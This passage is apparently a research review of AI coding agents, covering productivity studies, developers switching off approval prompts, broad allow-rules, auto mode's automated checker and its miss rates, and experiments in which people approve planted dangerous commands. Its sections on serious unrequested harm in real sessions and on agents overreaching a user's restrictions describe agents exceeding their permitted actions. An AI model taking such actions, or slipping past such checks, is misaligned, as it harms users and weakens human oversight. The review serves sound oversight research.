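Researchers who study output don't have to persuade anyone to work without AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with data on which AI tools they used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly one year earlier, because developers without a visible AI tool in the same year might have been using one privately. They compared activity in the 11 weeks before adoption with activity 21 to 30 weeks after it.

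The increase depends heavily on what one counts:

| Measure | What it counts | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Files | Different files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | Saved sets of related changes | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | Changes proposed for merging | +11% | +65% | +150% |
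| Projects | Different projects contributed to | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | Numbered versions packaged for users | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The last column also includes agents that work in the background, except for releases, which those agents can't make.

The widely quoted 180% increase in commits is the sum of three estimates (36 + 109 + 34). The first comes from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers went through the whole increase. The figure also averages individual percentages, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 50 to 100. The least active developers had by far the largest percentage gains. For the most active quarter, the same sum is about 90% (21 + 62 + 7).

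More commits also don't necessarily mean faster work, because the data don't include hours worked. People may adopt a tool just as they are starting a busy period. To find out how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a tool for packaging software that doesn't use AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. If none of that increase was due to Docker, busy periods could explain much of the 36% increase with autocomplete, but not most of the 109% increase with interactive agents.

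Demirer and colleagues argue that releases rise less than lines of code because people still have to review, combine and polish the code. Their model treats each stage of production as a mixture of what the previous stage delivers and the human work added to it. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, it gives:

growth at the next stage = (0.75 × G^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here G is the factor by which the previous stage grew. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the actual 1.51. Applied four more times, it predicts 1.09 times as many releases, close to the actual 1.10. In this model, human work soon becomes the limit. However much the lines of code grew, releases would rise by less than 10% unless people did more of the later work or AI took over some of it. Interactive agents do take over some of it, and they increased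 files, commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts from lines alone.

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a simplification, and other explanations are possible. Code may be wordier, which would inflate the line count. Developers may also put more into each release instead of releasing more often, in which case the 30% would understate what users receive. The release figures also leave out anyone who had made no release in the 11 weeks before adoption, including people who published their first program with AI's help. Among the rest, the increase was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code and close to zero for those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or Codex.

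The researchers also looked at whether people used the additional software. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents became common to about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps also increased in the Chrome Web Store and recovered somewhat in Google's Play Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of these stores. The researchers measured use by downloads, or by number of ratings in Apple's store, since Apple doesn't publish downloads. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

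Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly fail to reach users, and that this rules out a benefit from apps that better suit people's particular needs. The second conclusion goes too far. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps still reach that level. Total use may also be flat because people have no more time for apps, even if the new ones are good. The total also leaves out software that companies write for their own use and improvements to existing apps.

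In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to shift people and money to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. This makes sense if human work is the bottleneck, but it would help less if the shortage is of users.

### Agents at one large company

Many GitHub users write code only occasionally, so results from a company are more relevant to professional teams. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers operate by typing commands. They used early adopters' own history and data from colleagues who never used the agents to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24%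 more than that estimate, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. Microsoft's engineers already had other versions of Copilot, so the 24% is the gain from adding command-line agents to existing AI tools.

The gain lasted for the four months of the study, so it is less likely to have been just initial enthusiasm. The researchers also ran the same analysis with a false start date three months earlier and found no effect. But the engineers chose to adopt the agents, and they may have done so when they had suitable work. A comparison of each engineer's own weeks has the same problem. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more, but an engineer with a week of simple fixes may both use an agent more and merge more. All three researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

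Pull requests also vary in how much work they represent, and more of them can mean more review work for colleagues, as at the company He and colleagues studied. Michels and colleagues cite a similar pattern in data from Faros AI, a vendor that tracked 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster.

### Which claims have support

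The evidence that developers produce more code and more pull requests with agents is fairly strong, because it comes from different settings and busy periods can't fully explain such large increases. Agents likely save time on ordinary tasks too, but this is much less certain. METR's first result is still good evidence about experienced developers using early-2025 tools, but it no longer justifies claiming that AI slows such developers down today.

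Claims that AI makes developers several times as productive have much weaker support. In another analysis, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts would have taken without AI. For seven of its own technical staff, the estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long. METR calls this a soft upper bound on the productivity gain and believes the true gain is substantially lower. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that such estimates include work people wouldn't have done by hand, as with the academic's website.

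Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, bases his estimate on the amount of code instead. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher there achieves, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with him. The GitHub data are a reason to doubt the assumption, because developers who adopted interactive agents also changed about eight times as many lines but made only 20% more releases. Releases are a poor measure of research, so this doesn't refute Kwa's figure, but it shows that the number of lines is weak evidence of how much people achieve.

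Even an accurately measured time saving may not last when developers next change the same code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people built part of a website with either an agent that wrote the code or a chatbot that left them to write it themselves. The agent's users produced more accurate work at first but understood it less well. When they had to extend the code without the agent, they did no better than the chatbot's users.

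## How often do developers switch off approval prompts, and why?

Developers often let coding agents act without asking for approval. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, which turns approval prompts off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many other developers keep the prompts but save exceptions, some broad enough to allow almost any command.

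### From asking every time to never asking

A permission setting determines which actions an agent can take without the user's approval. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows approval prompts for most edits and commands. If it asks to run the online shop's tests and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow-rule for commands that begin the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rule also applies to future sessions in that repository, so one quick choice can stop these prompts for months.

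Developers can also write rules themselves, including deny rules, which block a command, and ask rules, which force a prompt. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow-rules, and follows the first one that matches, so a narrow allow-rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

In bypass mode, Claude Code doesn't ask for approval, so allow rules have no effect. Deny rules still apply, and by default a few very destructive commands, such as deleting the user's home folder, don't run automatically. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't damage the user's computer. Users see a warning until they accept responsibility for what the agent does, and it doesn't appear in later sessions.

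Auto mode, in which a second model judges the riskier actions, also removes most prompts. Anthropic made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and recent versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan. A developer who sees few prompts today may have kept the default. Anthropic's usage figures from February and June are from before this change, when new users started with the prompts on.

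OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings for Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. If a developer sets the approval policy to "never", the sandbox still applies, so an agent in a read-only sandbox can read files but not change them. Full access removes both the sandbox and the prompts, and OpenAI advises against it. A developer who has switched off the prompts may therefore have an agent that can only read files or one with almost no restrictions.

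### How one rule can allow almost anything

An allow-rule for every command that starts with "python" permits much more than a rule for the shop's test command, which covers one kind of task, though the two may look equally harmless. Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever instructions it receives. Those instructions can delete files, read saved passwords, send data to another computer or start other programs, and the rule allows all of these because it matches only the start of the command. Unless a sandbox or another rule prevents it, the agent can do almost anything the developer's account can do.

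Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. It adds that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. In the first case, nearly half of active users had an almost unlimited rule, and they were nearly everyone who had written a rule at all. In the second, about 24% of active users had an almost unlimited rule.

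In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a "sizable minority" of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had a rule allowing all commands beginning with "python". In Codex, this lets those commands run outside the sandbox.

Some people who save these rules probably don't realise how much they allow. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 61.7% of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But a developer who saves a rule allowing any Python command, and doesn't use a sandbox, has already let the agent read any file that they can read themselves. Claude Code's auto mode reduces this problem by suspending such broad rules while it is on.

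### What the usage figures count

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

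The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. A user had to start about five sessions a day, including weekends, to reach 750 in that time. These people are probably unlike most newcomers, and some may have preferred to work without prompts from the start. So the increase doesn't show that an ordinary user's habits will change as much. Anthropic also notes that prompts were on by default, so some users may have needed time to find the setting they wanted.

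Anthropic's main figures measure different things:

| Result | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About 20%, rising to over 40% | Sessions with full auto-approval, by the user's experience | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| 49.5% | Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands | June 2026 |
| 62% | Users who had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | June 2026 |
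| 25% | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | June 2026 |

These percentages can't be added together because the same person can appear in several of them. A developer who wrote a Python rule in March and tried bypass mode once in May counts towards both the 49.5% and the 62%. The 62% also combines very different behaviour, since it includes people who permanently approved a single test command and people who never see a prompt.

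The February figure of over 40% describes very experienced users, while the June figure of 25% covers everyone's sessions, so the difference between them doesn't show a fall. The 25% also excludes any sessions that start with the prompts on and switch to bypass mode later.

The share of sessions that start in bypass mode can also differ greatly from the share of developers who use it. Suppose nine developers each start ten sessions with approval prompts on, and a tenth developer starts 30 sessions in bypass mode. A quarter of all sessions (30 of 120) then start in bypass mode, but only one developer in ten uses it.

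Anthropic says the share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Developers may have become less patient with prompts, or they may just have had more time to encounter one they didn't want to see again. A saved rule remains until somebody deletes it, so the share would tend to rise even if attitudes stayed the same.

The 25% figure also doesn't separate sessions in isolated test environments, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable, from sessions on laptops that hold a company's passwords. Some of these sessions may have been in test environments, so at most 25% started in bypass mode against Anthropic's advice.

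There is less data on other companies' agents. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switch to full access, but they don't say how many. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) independently surveyed 203 users of agents including Claude Code, Copilot and Codex. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues asked about approving actions rather than switching prompts off, but their results show that users who keep prompts on don't always read them closely.

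### The reasons developers give

Approval prompts interrupt developers' work. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another read and approved the requests one by one, but found this exhausting.

Approval prompts disrupt long tasks most, because the agent may have to wait until somebody answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that with the original default, developers couldn't start a large task and walk away. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Anthropic chose this example to promote auto mode, but the problem is real. With ordinary prompts, the agent might have stopped within minutes and waited until morning for approval.

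Most prompts are also about harmless actions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 would have required approval. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected seven. A person answering the prompts would have had to read about 100 for each one the reviewer rejected. The reviewer can make mistakes, but this ratio helps explain why developers stop expecting to find anything wrong.

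Habit also makes some developers less careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. Most respondents also weighed the circumstances, and were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment (82.2%) or when they trusted the tool or its vendor (57.0%).

Developers could use a sandbox to get fewer prompts without giving up all protection. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "high-maintenance", because users have to configure it for each new capability. Bypass mode takes less work to set up, which makes it tempting even for people who know a sandbox is safer.

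Ignorance of the risks doesn't seem to be the main reason developers switch off approval prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who give agents more ambitious work may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, since hearing about incidents is unlikely to make anyone less careful.

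In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of developers refused to give blanket permission, preferring to be asked each time, and 47.7% said they read approval requests carefully.

### Does automated approval increase output?

Anthropic claims that among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't say whether it compared their output with that of other users or with their own earlier output.

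If it compared them with other users, self-selection could account for the whole difference. Suppose busy developers make 20 pull requests a month and the rest make ten, whether or not they use auto mode. If half of the people who choose auto mode are busy, but only a fifth of the others are, auto mode's users average 15 pull requests and the others average 12. That is 25% more, even though the mode has no effect. Comparing auto mode's users with their own earlier output would be better, but they may have turned it on just as they started a project that suited agents.

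The change of default allows a better test of the claim. Anthropic switched Team customers to auto mode in August but initially let Enterprise customers choose. Researchers could compare the change in output between all Team customers and all Enterprise customers, including people who rejected the new setting, so that nobody's choice of mode would determine their group. The result would apply only to auto mode, which keeps an automated check on risky actions, and not to bypass mode.

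### Have developers stopped supervising their agents?

Anthropic thinks auto-approval and interruptions both rise with experience because users move from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when necessary. Surveys give this some support. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

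Experienced users probably interrupt more often, and not just because more of their sessions run without approval prompts. If the interruption rate within each type of session stayed constant while the share of auto-approved sessions rose from 20% to 40%, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others. Such a large gap seems unlikely, though this calculation assumes that both types of session have about the same number of turns.

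But more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Their turns may also last longer, giving them more time to interrupt each one.

Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with dangerous actions. When Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons, the most common were that users wanted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) and that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Developers may be paying much more attention to the direction of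 the work than to individual commands.

Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with other checks. They compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, developers who gave more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. Autonomy had no significant link with the use of any safeguard. Developers who carefully reviewed most of the generated code were about as likely as the others to approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%). These are self-reports from volunteers, but they are evidence against the idea that people generally replace one check with another.

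How well developers can watch an agent also depends on how long it works. In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to follow. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, beyond Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention. Developers who run several agents at once also have to divide their attention.

Watching and interrupting works well when mistakes develop slowly. If the agent misunderstands the shop's delivery rule and starts rewriting the checkout page, a developer who notices after two minutes has lost little. But if the agent sends out a password or deletes data that has no backup, an interruption comes too late, so watching can't replace a check beforehand. Anthropic had Claude assess nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still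 about 8,000 actions. How much protection developers lose by switching off the prompts depends on how often they would have rejected a dangerous command when asked.

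## Do people catch dangerous commands when a prompt appears?

People often approve dangerous commands even when a prompt appears. In an experiment by Anthropic, 910 of 1,053 people approved a clearly dangerous command that appeared among ordinary prompts. In smaller independent experiments, where unsafe requests were common and judging them was the main task, people caught more but still missed many.

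### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests many users click without reading. That may be right, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless.

A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users catch dangerous commands. Suppose one prompt in every 100 is for a dangerous command. A user who rejected only that command would approve 99%, and a user who never read the prompts would approve 100%. If users approve 97%, they must be rejecting some harmless commands, perhaps because the agent is heading in the wrong direction. The three rejections in every 100 may or may not include the dangerous command. In OpenAI's snapshot, even an automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired of prompts,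 approved 99% of requests.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts, so rejections later fell from seven in 100 to three. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed better commands. The two figures may also cover different users, since people who switched to auto mode no longer answered most prompts.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to say no to the agent, but they would probably reject far more plans than commands even if they read both with the same care. A plan may solve the wrong problem, be too complicated or leave something out, while a command to list the files in a folder gives little reason to object.

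### One dangerous command per session

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

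The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
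| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve each command before it runs would raise the number blocked from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The person would have to answer every prompt for this small gain.

The testers also helped least where auto mode failed. They blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both may have missed some commands because those commands looked less dangerous.

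These results describe people who answer one prompt after another. The study didn't test whether people would do better or worse if they saw only the few commands that auto mode flagged as doubtful.

### How people get used to warnings

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate didn't change.

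Habituation, a weakening response to something seen repeatedly, is a likely reason people miss dangerous commands. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that people form a mental model of a message when they first see it. When a similar message appears, the brain automatically compares it with that model and responds less if the two match. Approval prompts are very prone to this because the box and buttons stay the same while only the command changes.

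Vance and colleagues measured people's brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to security warnings fell during the week and recovered only partly overnight. In a second experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded permission warnings less and less over three weeks. The decline was much slower for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. This suggests that repetition causes part of the problem, because growing trust in the apps should have affected both groups.

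Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) also describe brain-imaging evidence that responses to security warnings weaken with repetition (*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*). A review, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, cites a study in which people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first and two seconds after three exposures.

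An earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues resembles Anthropic's more closely. They showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed its text, and only 14% noticed immediately. The tasks were different, so the close match with Anthropic's 13.6% is a coincidence, but in both experiments most people failed to react to new text in a familiar box. Vance and colleagues criticise such laboratory studies for showing far more warnings in a short session than people normally see. That objection is weaker for coding agents, because Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

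### Other reasons for missing the danger

Habituation during the session explains only a small part of the testers' failure to block dangerous commands. Even early on, they approved about 83% of them. If they had kept blocking commands at that early rate, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143 and still approved 874.

Some testers may have been habituated before they started. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments showing that habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings people have never seen. Someone who has clicked away thousands of cookie notices may therefore pay little attention even to their first approval prompt. The paper also cites an experiment in which 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and more than half of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings.

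The decline from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. If it used a fixed time, testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have seen more of them by then, so the group with 50 or more prompts would include more people who had never read them carefully.

Other testers may have read the command without recognising the danger. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, but the danger may be less clear to a tester than to a security engineer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

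Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the same commands to similar people with no other task and asking them which are dangerous. If most recognised the danger, the testers' problem would mainly have been inattention. If few did, reading the prompts more carefully wouldn't have helped the testers much.

People may also skip prompts because reading them rarely reveals a dangerous command. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to check, a developer reads for nearly three hours for every dangerous command they find. That is worthwhile if the command would publish customers' card details, but not if it would delete a file that the developer can restore in a minute. The developer has to decide whether to read the prompt before knowing how much harm the command could do.

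It is also hard to tell habit from justified trust in research on code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed agents' code approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. It favours habituation as the explanation, arguing that people whose trust was justified would approve more code but inspect it just as thoroughly. This argument is weak, because someone with good reason to trust an agent also has good reason to inspect its work less, and better code gives reviewers less to comment on. Experiments with planted dangerous commands avoid part of this problem, because the command is dangerous even if the person had good reason to look at it only quickly.

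### Would developers protect their own code better?

The testers had little to lose, so one who assumed that the study's environment was disposable could reasonably approve a command that would delete everything in it. Developers told Salerno and colleagues that they were more willing to grant permission in isolated environments, so they would probably reject dangerous commands more often when their own work was at risk.

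On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and higher stakes don't always make people check more. Wu and colleagues surveyed 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, these developers reported approving requests without close review more often than others did. They may use agents more, and their answers are self-reports, but the results don't support the idea that important work makes people read prompts.

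It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Experienced developers might recognise more of the dangerous commands, but they might also be more used to approving prompts because they have answered more of them.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and it published the study in an article explaining why auto mode would become the default. The test was also easy for an automated check because the commands were clearly dangerous. Willison accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

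The 89% figure also doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks safe commands. A check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones, but it would have been useless. *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites Anthropic's earlier figures, in which auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. Its own independent test, on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate.

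Even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong blocks than right ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. If auto mode catches 89% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the safe ones, it stops about nine dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. These false alarms may be acceptable, since the agent can often find another way to do the work, but a block doesn't prove that an action was dangerous. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but doesn't say how many of the blocks were correct.

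Auto mode has been the default for many users since August 2026, but Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes the agent makes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Anthropic's experiment gives little reason to rely on such a review if the critical command is one prompt among hundreds. A developer who sets aside time to study one important change may do much better.

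### What independent experiments found

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 actions proposed by an agent, such as sending a file or buying something. Six of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a report. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows the report contains the full invoice data.

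In a study by Hossain and colleagues, participants who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions and 91.7% of the safe ones. The clearest display repeated the user's restriction and explained in one statement what the action would do, given the earlier steps. Participants who saw it approved 24.2% of the unsafe actions and 85.8% of the safe ones. They took a median of 33 seconds per decision, compared with 16 seconds for the ordinary prompt. The study had only 20 participants per display and no preregistered analysis, so the exact rates are uncertain.

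Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and let the assistant complete 94.1% of those the task required. They seem to have considered the consequences, since 30 of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of the unrequested actions were arguably useful, so approving one wasn't always a mistake.

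| Experiment | Unsafe or unrequested actions | Share of these blocked | Safe or required actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, clearest display | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Yan, a prompt for every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |

Participants in the two independent experiments did much better than Anthropic's testers, even though the danger was often harder to see. Their only task was to judge the agent's requests, unsafe requests were common, and a session of 12 or 18 decisions gave them little time to become habituated to the prompts. Developers usually answer prompts while thinking about something else, which encourages complacency. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most, but they suggest that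 people can tell safe requests from unsafe ones under better conditions.

Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to create those conditions. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight harmless actions, so participants saw only ten prompts, including all seven for unrequested actions. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, a slightly smaller share than people who answered all 18 prompts. Another group wrote rules in advance and mostly chose to be asked each time. They saw about 11 prompts on average and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. Yan didn't assign everyone to this last group at random, and people who had banned a type of action never saw prompts for it. Eighteen prompts are also too few to cause the fatigue that may develop after 50. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that people will read each prompt more carefully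 if they see fewer of them.

People often overestimate how well they detect danger. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive AI risks, but only 2.7% recognised that someone was using an agent to deceive them. Developers who say they read approval requests carefully may therefore catch fewer dangerous commands than they think.

### Serious harm in real sessions

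Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded the severity of any harm out of 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious at 7 or above, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

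The lower percentage for auto mode doesn't establish that it caused less harm, because the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions in each mode, and five in each contain serious harm. If the systems flag all ten of these, but flag 80 manual sessions and 200 auto-mode sessions in total, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.5% of the flagged auto-mode sessions contain serious harm. These are almost exactly the published figures, even though the two modes are equally safe in this example. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

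Developers also were not assigned to a mode at random. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on important systems, where mistakes do more harm, and that would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode lets agents work for longer, so each session has more opportunities for harm, which would make auto mode look worse.

Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may also never have triggered a prompt, because the broadest allow-rules apply in Manual mode but not in auto mode. Part of the difference could therefore come from allow-rules developers had saved, rather than from dangerous commands they saw and approved.

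## What has gone wrong when code or actions went unchecked?

Researchers can look for faulty code by scanning public repositories, and several have compared AI-generated code with human-written code. Public evidence about unapproved actions comes mostly from individual accidents, and the people involved don't always agree on what happened.

### An early experiment on insecure code

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them students, five short programming tasks in which a mistake could create a security weakness. They randomly chose 33 participants to have an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI language model that shares its name with the company's later coding agent. The other 14 worked without it, but everyone could search the web. The researchers then judged which answers were fully secure:

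| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 7 of 33 (21%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Sign a message | 1 of 33 (3%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Open files from one folder only | 4 of 33 (12%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Add an entry to a database | 12 of 33 (36%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Format a number in the language C | 7 of 33 (21%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

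The second group is so small that one person changes its result by seven percentage points. Across all five tasks, after adjusting for security training and experience, access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer. But the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, so the abstract's claim that participants with access to the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code" is a little too strong.

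On every task, participants with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than those without it did. Participants who trusted the assistant most tended to give the least secure answers. On the folder task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers.

Some participants checked only whether the code worked. One received an insecure program for signing messages, added a missing line, wrote tests, and submitted the program when it passed. Such tests can confirm that the program produces a signature, but they can't rule out that an attacker could forge one. On the folder task, the assistant often produced code that checked whether a file's path began with "/safedir". The path "/safedir/../passwords" also begins that way, but the two dots lead back out of the folder. To find the flaw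 by testing, a developer would have to think of trying such a path.

Participants substantially edited 87% of the secure answers, so the assistant rarely supplied secure code they could use unchanged. Today's models are much better than Codex, and the percentages no longer describe what assistants produce. But developers can still make the mistake of testing only whether the code works.

### Writing faults and missing them

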